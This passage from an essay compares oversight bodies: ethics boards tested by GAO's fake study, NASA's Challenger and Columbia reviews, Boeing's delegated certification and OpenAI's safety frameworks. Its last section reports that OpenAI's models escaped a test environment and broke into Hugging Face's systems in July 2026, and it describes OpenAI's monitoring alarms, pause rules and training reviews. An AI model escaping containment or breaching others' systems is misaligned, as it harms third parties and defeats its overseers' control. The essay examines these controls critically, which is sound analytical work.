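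GAO tested only three boards. Even if it had picked them at random, one failure in three would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1% to 91%. It instead chose boards that asked for little initial paperwork. Erica Heath, the president of another review company, said in Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009) that GAO had picked "the low-hanging fruit of the industry" and that two of the three had still refused. The boards may also have judged different files, since Kutz's testimony suggests that only Coast received the false claim about FDA clearance. GAO tested no university boards, so the operation can't show whether commercial boards do worse than university boards.

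Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the board had followed FDA rules and that nobody had tried to defraud it like this before. He asked why GAO had not tested 40 or 50 boards. Coast added checks on FDA clearance, doctors' credentials and whether the applicant existed. It admitted in a statement quoted in ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* that it had relied too much on its members' professional credentials. The FDA sent Coast a warning letter in April 2009, and the board closed soon after.

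### What boards' records show

At the hearing, Representative Ed Markey said Coast's documents showed that it had approved all 356 proposals it reviewed in five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Dueber disputed the count. He thought the figures came from a set of audits, and said Coast had approved more studies than that and had reversed some approvals after auditing them.

Outright rejection is rare at many ethics boards, as their own accounts show, so a board that never rejects a study may look like a rubber stamp without being unusual. The National Academies summarise a year of decisions at an American teaching hospital. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* covers a faculty of tropical medicine in Thailand, and *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* covers the Israeli army's board. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review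 board review* reports on a board with an unusually high refusal rate.

| Board | Rejected or not approved | Deferred | Approved with comments or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American teaching hospital, one year | none of 168 | 8% | 64% |
| Thai faculty, clinical studies, 2010–2013 | 2% | 13% | 85% |
| Israeli military, 2013–2015 | 6% (19 of 321) | not reported | 42% |
| Board with high refusals, five years | 26% (56 of 215) | not reported | not reported |

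Most boards ask for changes far more often than they refuse. *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations* cites boards in Africa and South America that sent back 80% to 90% of protocols at the first review. American boards seem to have become more active in the early 1970s. In a 1969 survey, 34% had never changed or rejected a project, but in 1974 and 1975 boards at 61 institutions asked for changes or more information in half of cases.

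Rejections are rare partly because some weak proposals never reach a final vote. Of the 13 proposals deferred at the American hospital, researchers dropped four and resubmitted nine, which the board then approved. Staff at the Israeli board screened out 13 proposals with insurmountable flaws before the members saw them. Counting those as refusals raises the board's refusal rate from 6% to nearly 10%. The Thai figures leave out 13 studies that the researchers withdrew or that the board closed after waiting too long for a reply.

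A board's low rejection rate could be a sign of success if the changes it requires make dangerous studies safer. In the American survey of 1974 and 1975, boards often had consent forms rewritten, but the new versions were not significantly easier to read or more complete. Coast's only significant demand on the fake study was also for a simpler consent form, which would not have reduced the risk from the litre of unknown fluid.

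Researchers may also hold back proposals they expect a board to refuse, or a board may not be reading closely. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Coast's figures do look a little odd. At the Thai rejection rate for clinical studies, a board would refuse about seven of 356 proposals, and the chance of refusing none would be less than one in 1,000. But Coast may have received more routine studies, and the teaching hospital's board refused nothing either. Coast's handling of the fake device is much better evidence against it.

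The board with the high refusal rate rejected proposals from its own organisation's researchers significantly more often than those from outsiders. One would expect the opposite if its members were protecting colleagues, although outsiders may have submitted better-prepared proposals.

### Fees, speed and the choice of board

Coast charged for its reviews and had revenue of $9.3 million in the year before the hearing. It sent potential customers a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study". Its board normally voted within 48 hours of receiving a protocol. Dueber said that the coupon was ordinary marketing and that the board's members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income. This separation should help, but the patent office's apparent response to fee income suggests that it may not be enough.

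Customers' preferences add to the pressure. GAO also created a fake review board with a three-legged dog as its president, registered it with the government and advertised "Fast Approval!". Five real companies enquired about its services, and a sixth sent it documents for a trial involving invasive surgery, seeking approval for a new site. According to the hearing's chairman, a research coordinator said the company chose the board for its low price and quick turnaround. One company is weak evidence about a whole market, but the case shows that a board can attract business without any ability to detect harm.

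A company refused by one board can also try another. Despite its two refusals, GAO's invented company could have started its trial with Coast's approval as far as the ethics boards were concerned, though a real device of this kind would also have needed the FDA's permission. Separate boards therefore form what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, in which one acceptance is enough. If each board has a one in five chance of passing a dangerous study, and their errors are independent, a company that tries three boards has a 49% chance of getting it approved.

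In 2002 the government considered making researchers disclose earlier boards' decisions, but dropped the idea in 2006. An FDA official told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the agency had seen little sign of a problem. She said companies may approach several boards just to start sooner, and boards at dozens of trial sites would struggle to exchange all their reviews. Coast's coupon had noted that using more than one board was not banned, and invited customers to compare its service with another board's. Dueber, who said the coupon predated him, supported a shared database of submissions, which would have shown Coast that two other boards had doubts about the device.

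Commercial boards are faster. Among the boards GAO interviewed for its 2023 report, two independent ones took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two at universities or similar institutions took about 18 weeks. A larger study of 263 boards found that research needing a full board meeting took an average of 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards, but it gave no figure for independent boards.

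The commercial boards' speed does not show that they are careless, because these figures measure how long a proposal waits, not how long anyone spends reading it. Experts told GAO that independent boards often meet at least weekly, pay their members and can afford more staff, while university boards rely heavily on volunteers with other jobs. Some universities also send a study through a separate scientific committee first. Waiting six weeks for the next meeting does not improve the review. The two boards that found the flaws in the fake device study were also commercial.

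A shrinking number of firms does this work. GAO counted 31 organisations running independent boards in April 2021 and estimated that 19 still did at the time of its review. These boards made up 2% of American boards but reviewed almost half of investigational drug research in 2021, though the pandemic may have held back universities. Private equity firms, which buy companies to increase their value and sell them, have financed much of the consolidation. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (July 2026) reports that two companies, Advarra and WCG, handle nearly all drug trials that go to for-profit boards. It quotes GAO's warning that boards with private equity investors may focus less on harm to subjects because of an emphasis on speed and profit.

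Federal policy has encouraged the trend. Since 2020, most government-funded studies that run at several institutions have had to use a single board. This saves much repeated work and prevents one eccentric local board from delaying its part of a trial. But if the single board overlooks a danger, another is unlikely to catch it. If other ethics boards are as inconsistent as the animal committees, the second opinions this policy removes had some value.

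Nobody has shown that owners or fees change what these boards approve, partly because few of the boards let researchers watch. Between 2015 and 2017, one research team asked for interviews or permission to observe meetings at 49 boards that review studies for several sites. Nine of the 11 academic boards agreed in some form, as did four of the eight government boards, but only seven of the 30 commercial ones. The four largest commercial boards all declined. Some administrators had wanted to take part, but their companies' owners saw no business advantage in it. What researchers learn about commercial boards will therefore come mostly from the smaller and more willing ones, though the refusals don't mean that the other boards review badly.

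Government inspectors rarely visit review boards. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections aims for three or four routine inspections a year. Spread evenly over about 2,300 boards, these would give each board one visit every 17 years. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, so a board with tidy minutes and the right membership could pass while approving dangerous studies. GAO recommended that the agencies assess each year whether they inspect enough boards and look for ways to measure how well boards protect people. The health department agreed. GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* had already reported in 1996 that hardly any data directly measured the effectiveness of the rules.

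Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for policy changes, wants the government to set performance standards for boards and give the agencies more money. It also wants boards to consider data from similar studies that failed, and Congress to require boards to judge whether a trial is scientifically valid. That requirement would add a question to every board's mandate and so settle the argument that followed Goldman and Katz's test. It might also slow commercial boards, as scientific review seems to have slowed boards at universities.

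None of these proposals would stop a company from choosing and paying its own reviewer. Performance standards resemble the checks in the Gujarat experiment, but that reform also barred plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

### The complaint that boards are too strict

Social scientists often have the opposite complaint. *Do IRBs Pass the Minimal Harm Test?* describes boards that delayed or blocked studies which could not conceivably have posed more than minimal risk. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) reports accounts of boards that demanded absurd changes, or refused a survey because its questions might embarrass the adults answering it. Some medical researchers complain that boards spend scarce time on studies with hardly any risk, and that a second board often reaches a different decision on the same study.

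These are mostly individual stories, and a researcher will remember an absurd refusal much longer than a routine approval. One of the few counts comes from a 1987 survey of political science departments, which the National Academies summarise. Boards had cleared 159 projects without changes and 22 after changes, and had refused none. Three of 29 departments reported significant problems. The survey is old and fewer than half of the department heads replied, but it suggests that boards rarely blocked this kind of research outright. Its figures leave out any students who changed their topic to avoid the board.

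Delay is easier to measure and may do more damage. Suppose a new treatment would save 100 lives a year. If a review takes 18 weeks instead of three and delays the treatment by the full 15 weeks, about 29 people die who could have lived. Few trials lead to a treatment like that, and a slow review doesn't always delay the final result. The board isn't responsible for every delay either. An interviewee in Relias Media's *Social scientists take issue with IRB aversion to risk* said that many researchers at his college apply late in the school year and then complain about the time pressure.

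In surveys that the Good Science Project cites, many researchers said boards seemed to care more about protecting themselves or the university from liability than about protecting subjects. Researchers can only guess at a board's motives, but their view fits the theory that reviewers become too strict when people notice, and blame them for, only the harms they miss. Commercial boards have an extra reason to be lenient, because they lose customers if they are too difficult. The theory therefore predicts that university boards will tend to be too strict and commercial boards too lax. Nobody has tested this by sending both kinds of board the same proposals.

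People who deal with ethics boards generally approve of them, but many doubt their competence. In a mid-1970s survey of researchers and board members, at least 96% of every group agreed that review had protected subjects to some extent. Yet 43% of medical researchers and 49% of behavioural and social scientists said that their board made judgments it was not qualified to make, as did between 21% and 28% of board members. The boards that requested the most changes were the least popular, so a university that judged its board by researchers' satisfaction would reward it for requesting fewer changes.

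### Whether both complaints can be right

Critics disagree about whether boards should reject studies more or less readily, but the test submissions suggest that boards' poor ability to detect problems matters at least as much as their threshold for rejection. The boards in Goldman and Katz's study objected to different faults in the same consent forms, and many of them passed the flawed designs. The animal committees mostly approved what another committee had disapproved. A board that can't reliably tell a dangerous study from a harmless one will make both kinds of mistake, such as delaying a harmless questionnaire and approving a risky trial with a misleading consent form. Changing its threshold would satisfy one group of critics at the expense of the other.

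Better detection is hard to reward when nobody measures it. Boards can count the problems they find, but APS Observer's *The IRB Review System* argues that this count doesn't measure effectiveness, because it doesn't show whether fewer people are harmed. The article suggests comparing how often harmful incidents happen from one decade to the next. This would measure harm itself, but serious incidents are uncommon, and research methods change over a decade for many reasons unrelated to review.

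A larger version of GAO's test would be quicker. Investigators could write pairs of proposals that are identical except for a serious flaw in one, and send them at random to university and commercial boards. They could count the flawed proposals that each kind of board approved and the sound ones it refused. To distinguish reliably between a miss rate of 20% and one of 40%, they would need about 80 reviews of flawed proposals per kind of board. There are plenty of university boards, but if only 19 organisations run commercial ones, each would have to receive at least four flawed proposals without noticing the pattern.

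## Accident investigations of safety review panels

Most of the evidence on safety review panels comes from investigations after disasters, because researchers cannot test a launch panel by sending it a dummy rocket with a planted flaw. These investigators can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Each space shuttle flight had to pass a series of flight readiness reviews, whose mandate was to decide whether it could go ahead. Contractors first certified their own hardware in writing, then managers at NASA's centres endorsed it, and a senior headquarters official chaired a final review about two weeks before launch.

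Challenger passed its final review on 15 January 1986, where nobody mentioned the O-rings, the rubber-like seals that kept hot gas from leaking through the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. In 1985 NASA had placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the top two levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

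On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). On earlier flights, the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C). The engineers sent charts to NASA, and at about 8:45 pm they began a conference call with managers at Kennedy Space Center and at Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters.

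Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that a cold O-ring is harder and takes longer to seal. The worst leak of soot past the first of a joint's two seals had also occurred on an earlier flight at 53°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch until the O-rings reached 53°F.

The NASA managers asked Boisjoly to put a number on the risk, and he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy remembered objecting that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

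Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm one of them, Joe Kilminster, told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. The managers reasoned that the first seal could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would hold if the first failed. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

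Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that on the evening before the launch "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He had not noticed the change at the time. Boisjoly described the same reversal. He had opposed the launch and Lund had agreed to it, so their matching testimony is fairly strong evidence that the reversal happened.

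The engineers could not have met this burden of proof. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the other five joints held the next day, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. But the engineers had good grounds to say that nobody had shown the joints were safe at 26°F, which would have been enough under the usual burden of proof.

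NASA's George Hardy would not overrule the contractor, so Thiokol in effect had a veto over the Challenger launch. Thiokol recommended against launching, then reversed its position within the hour, although its mandate had not changed. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had done so to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol therefore had little real power to stop the launch, despite its formal authority.

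The reversal also kept the objection from reaching the people in charge. Mulloy regarded the issue as settled at his level and didn't mention it when he spoke to the shuttle programme manager later that night about the weather. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

Nobody thought to invite a safety specialist to the call the night before Challenger's launch. In its chapter on the "silent safety program", the Rogers Commission reports that NASA's chief engineer, responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. The safety staff had the data but never compiled it to show that the O-rings in the booster joints had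 problems on only one of the first nine shuttle flights but on more than half of the next sixteen.

### Vaughan's rival account

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) explains why she concluded, after years of studying NASA's records, that managers had followed the rules. She had expected to confirm that they had broken the rules to keep to the schedule. A launch constraint required an extra review before a flight but did not forbid the flight. A waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared in the risk assessments for every part of the shuttle.

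Vaughan found that engineers repeated the same sequence flight after flight. They noticed O-ring damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and decided that the joint still had enough margin. When the next flight returned safely, they used the damage they had just accepted as the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the assessments in which the earlier damage was accepted.

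The readiness reviews did little to interrupt this process. Engineers at the lowest level could argue about the boosters for a whole day, but the top-level review covered the matter in two pages and ten minutes. Senior reviewers saw the conclusion without the doubts behind it, so extra layers of review did little to help detect problems.

Vaughan also questions whether managers would launch regardless of the consequences. NASA had delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay. In her account, schedule and cost mattered mainly because they had shaped which compromises engineers and managers considered normal.

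Boisjoly and Vaughan differ on how united the engineers were. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching. Vaughan counts 15 working engineers on the call and notes that the commission heard only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Both may be right, because Boisjoly added that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. He disliked Vaughan's account and told her it made the engineers sound like puppets.

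The commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk, so it and Vaughan differ partly in emphasis. Vaughan's case is stronger for the years before the launch because she read far more of the record. But a gradual loss of caution does not fully explain the evening before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers did object and the company withdrew the objection after NASA challenged it.

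A mandate that set a firm burden of proof might have stopped the launch on 27 January. It would have done less in 1984 or 1985, when the engineers had an analysis that seemed to meet the burden and nobody was asking for a halt. To catch the problem then, somebody outside the project would have had to ask why the amount of damage considered acceptable kept growing.

### Columbia and the safety office that stayed quiet

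In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The damaged wing failed when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had been striking shuttles since the first flight, and NASA had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces part of the failure to the way NASA paid for safety work. After Challenger, the presidential commission recommended a safety office that had direct authority across the agency and was independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created a headquarters office, but its head lacked direct authority. In 1990 GAO found that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It suggested central funding, which NASA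 never introduced. A review team in 1999 and a task force in 2002 also told NASA that its safety organisation was not independent enough.

John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS that the shuttle programme's budget and workforce had each fallen by 40% in the 1990s. NASA also cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half, and safety careers lost prestige. By 2003, according to the board, the programme was deciding for itself how much safety oversight it needed.

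NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board found that safety staff were mostly silent in the decisions about Columbia. The engineers who studied the foam strike during the flight had a vague assignment and little direct contact with the managers in charge. Programme leaders had decided that the strike was a maintenance issue long before any analysis began, and they did not authorise pictures of the wing because they saw no need for them. Much like Boisjoly, the engineers needed evidence of danger before managers would listen, but could not collect that evidence without the managers' support.

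The 2002 task force suggested that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to each launch. The board called this imperfect but agreed that somebody independent should be able to halt a launch. Its own main proposal was a technical authority, a group of engineers who would be separate from the programme's managers and would control the technical requirements and every waiver. Board member Stephen Turcotte gave the reason in Warwick's news report: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

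A reviewer with a launch-day veto applies whatever standard is in force by then. NASA had come to accept both foam strikes and eroded O-rings over many flights, so such a reviewer could have checked Columbia against the accepted standard and approved the launch. A technical authority would have had to agree to each change in the standard. This part of the recommendation therefore addresses the problem Vaughan identified in Challenger better than a veto does.

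To show that the arrangement works, the board cited the US Navy's reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently verifies Air Force launches. Rockets under that system had failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the board picked organisations with good records, and the rockets, budgets and customers differed as well as the reviewers.

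The board's view of Challenger isn't independent support for Vaughan either, because she worked on its staff. *NASA Cultures*, the section of a NASA history that contains her comparison of the two accidents, notes that she largely wrote the board report's chapter on their shared history.

### A review that held

In November 2008, a small piece broke off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen in the shuttle Endeavour. The flight ended safely, but engineers feared that a fragment could puncture a fuel line on the next flight, Discovery's STS-119 mission. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article in NASA's own magazine, describes the three readiness reviews that followed.

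At the first review, on 3 February 2009, engineers said they did not understand the flow of gas around the valve well enough to estimate the chance of another break. *Agency FRR change to NET Feb 19 for STS-119* (Bergin, 2009) reports that it was normal for a review to approve a flight while some work was still open. At that stage, people expected approval to come eventually. Managers had a reason to hurry because a launch after mid-March would conflict with a Russian flight to the space station and disrupt the later schedule.

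The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours, with well over a hundred people in the room. Results were still arriving during the meeting, and a chart of safety margins had entries marked "TBD" (to be determined). One engineer took a phone call and then told the room that an impact test had used fragments made of a softer material than the real ones.

Towards the end, the chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, spoke about what a delay would mean for the space station and the shuttle schedule. Some people heard this as pressure, others as useful context. He then gave the groups 40 minutes to confer and polled them one at a time. The engineering and safety organisations said no. *Shuttle launch put on hold* (Harwood, 2009) reported that night that managers left without setting a launch date.

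The 40-minute break can be compared with Thiokol's half-hour break in 1986. That year, four managers spoke for the company without a vote from its engineers, and the officials who would decide on the launch were not on the call. In 2009, the groups with doubts gave their own verdicts directly to the person who would decide. They needed to show only that they lacked enough evidence to call the valve safe, not that it would fail.

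In the next two weeks, engineers developed a way to use electric currents to find cracks in the valves. Earlier methods had required polishing the part, which made it unfit to fly. The engineers also found that small cracks seemed to grow too slowly to cause a failure within one flight. The third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery flew safely on 15 March.

Part of the mandate had changed since the Columbia accident. NASA had set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which carried out independent tests and reviews across the agency, according to NASA's 2004 recovery plan. *STS-126 MPS#2 GH2 Flow Control Valve Broken Poppet* describes the centre's own study of the new inspection method. Practice had also changed. One engineer left the second review disappointed by the missing data but relieved that people had listened, which she said had not always happened.

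The new arrangements were probably not the only reason for the result. The valve had visibly broken only three months earlier, whereas O-ring damage and foam strikes had become familiar over years. The engineers also had weeks to work on the problem, compared with one evening in 1986. Gerstenmaier seems to have been unusually patient, too. NASA's chief safety officer recalled that he never appeared worried about time, and a less patient chairman might have got a different answer under the same rules. Many people in the room would also have remembered the loss of Columbia only six years before.

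Nobody knows whether the second review prevented an accident. Discovery might have flown safely in February, in which case the refusal was technically a false rejection. It was still sensible given what people knew at the time, and it delayed the flight by only a few weeks.

### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

Some Boeing employees review the company's aircraft on behalf of the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new design meets safety rules, but it delegates much of the work to large manufacturers under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing selects qualified employees, who stay on its payroll while they inspect designs and test results and make official findings for the FAA. About 1,500 people had this role when the 737 MAX was under scrutiny, and the FAA office that supervised them had only a few dozen staff.

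The FAA has practical reasons to delegate safety reviews to Boeing's engineers. It could not easily hire enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. But their careers depend on the company that wants the approval. Boeing surveyed these reviewers in 2016, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported the results in its 2020 investigation of the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how often reviewers gave in to pressure, and those under pressure may have been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were afraid.

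Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing had first designed MCAS for high speeds and then extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail much further. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about this change. The group, which was responsible for training requirements, removed MCAS from its report, and airlines' manuals and training left it out.

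The House committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that the FAA itself heard of it.

The FAA's training group did not depend on Boeing for its pay, but this independence did not ensure that it got the information it needed. Employees inside Boeing had better access to information but were less independent. The scheme therefore needed a strong duty to pass on bad news, and it had none that worked.

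Congress ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the panel reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had changed how its reviewers were managed, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees had different views of the company's safety culture.

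In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a reviewer to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the reviewer believed the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the allegation is right, the reviewer resisted, which counts in the scheme's favour, but reviewers could still come under pressure after the reorganisation. Later that month the FAA again let Boeing issue final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

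### What accident reports leave out

Investigators who find a weak safety office after a crash reasonably suspect that it contributed, but the accident alone can't show how much it added to the risk. The same kind of readiness review that cleared Challenger's last flight had cleared 24 earlier shuttle flights that returned safely. NASA's programmes also kept funding their own safety offices through more than 80 successful flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Estimating the added risk would also require studying similar organisations that had strong safety offices, and those that had weak ones and no accident.

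Knowing the outcome also changes which evidence investigators look for. The Challenger commission had three months, and Vaughan found that its members searched a huge archive by name and keyword. According to the commission's report, a NASA engineer called the booster design unacceptable in 1977. In the original memo, he wrote that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable and listed changes that would fix it.

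Witnesses, like investigators, already know the outcome when they give their accounts. Challenger's launch director told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the recommendation against launching below 53°F. He probably believed it, but few people would say anything else after seven deaths. The Columbia investigators promised witnesses confidentiality to get franker answers, and the board kept those interviews from the public. The promise may have made the findings more accurate, but outsiders can't check them against the interviews.

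Perhaps the largest gap in accident investigations is the number of warnings that turned out to be groundless. Boisjoly's 1985 memo warned of "catastrophe", which looks unmistakable now, but NASA used the word as a standard label for the worst effect a part's failure could have. According to Vaughan, more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters.

The right response depends on how often such warnings prove correct. Suppose engineers raise one serious objection before each of 25 launches, and one of the 25 is right. A panel that acted on every objection would delay 24 sound launches to prevent one disaster. That is worthwhile if the disaster would be more than 24 times as bad as a delay, as the loss of a shuttle and its crew plainly would be. If engineers instead raised 20 objections before each launch, only one in 500 would be right, and a panel that heeded them all might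 never approve a launch. The Challenger and Columbia reports do not give the figures needed to tell which case applied.

Review bodies could record every objection, including those that people withdraw, and check later whether further tests supported it. The record from the night before the Challenger launch would then have included Thiokol's first recommendation, against launching, as well as its second, in favor.

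## The powers and duties of review bodies at AI companies

AI companies write the mandates of their own review bodies and revise them often, within limits that California and the European Union have begun to set. OpenAI published four documents on the subject between May and November 2026. On paper, its reviewers now have more power over training a model than over releasing it, although the people with that power include OpenAI's heads of research.

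### How OpenAI decides on a release

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under it, staff run automated tests on a new model and summarise the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for slower, more expensive tests, such as laboratory studies. A model has High capability if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by enabling someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it could create a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

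For a model with High capability, staff write a second report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards, and the chief executive or a designee then decides. For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI also promised to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards.

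The advisory group has the final word on a few matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model might lead to disaster and so shape what the testers look for. It also rules on whether doubtful cases fall under the framework. When staff disagree about publishing an incident, the group decides, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety rules.

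Leadership also appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The framework does not require that leadership hear from members who disagreed. In 1986, Thiokol's managers gave NASA a single answer on behalf of a divided company, and a chair could similarly give leadership a single answer from a divided group without meaning to hide anything.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the company's leadership. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (September 2024) that the committee would have authority to delay launches. OpenAI confirmed and extended this power in October 2025, when it changed its corporate structure and made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release.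 Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, describes safety and security as the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control.

The committee therefore has something close to a veto, but the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require its approval before a release. The committee can see how the process works and demand reports, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether it hears about a problem in time. Challenger's launch director, for example, had the power to stop the launch but never learned of Thiokol's objections.

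OpenAI's reviewers may also take other companies' models into account. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework requires no extra approval to relax safeguards on these grounds, so the same executives who want a release can decide that a competitor's model makes it acceptable.

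### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It has a different scope from the older document.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Releases that might cross a new danger threshold, including major agents for internal use | Models that the laws cover, mainly once OpenAI has released them |
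| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control |
| Who judges the safeguards | The advisory group assesses them and leadership decides | No decision-maker named; refers to the older framework |
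| Oversight | The Safety and Security Committee | For the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary |

The newer framework covers more kinds of harm, but its reviewers will probably have little evidence on some of them. OpenAI admits that it has only begun to work out how to assess manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

The newer framework also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail. This could help later reviewers know which assumptions to check as the model's uses change.

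OpenAI also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is safe, as Thiokol's engineers needed. But OpenAI presents this as an example of past caution and doesn't promise to do so every time.

### Reviewing a training run

Both frameworks concentrate on release, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a revision of the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as deployment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the original, largely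 written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI kept using the old thresholds in the meantime. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model in the Critical category for the first time.

Under an OpenAI rule from August, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas at the release stage leadership can go ahead while the advisory group is still undecided.

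The September guidelines add a formal review before training. OpenAI wants a written safety case before it starts or continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The safety case has to cover how the training discourages bad behaviour and how OpenAI confines and monitors the model. Someone who did not write the safety case then looks for weaknesses in it and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, then review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run.

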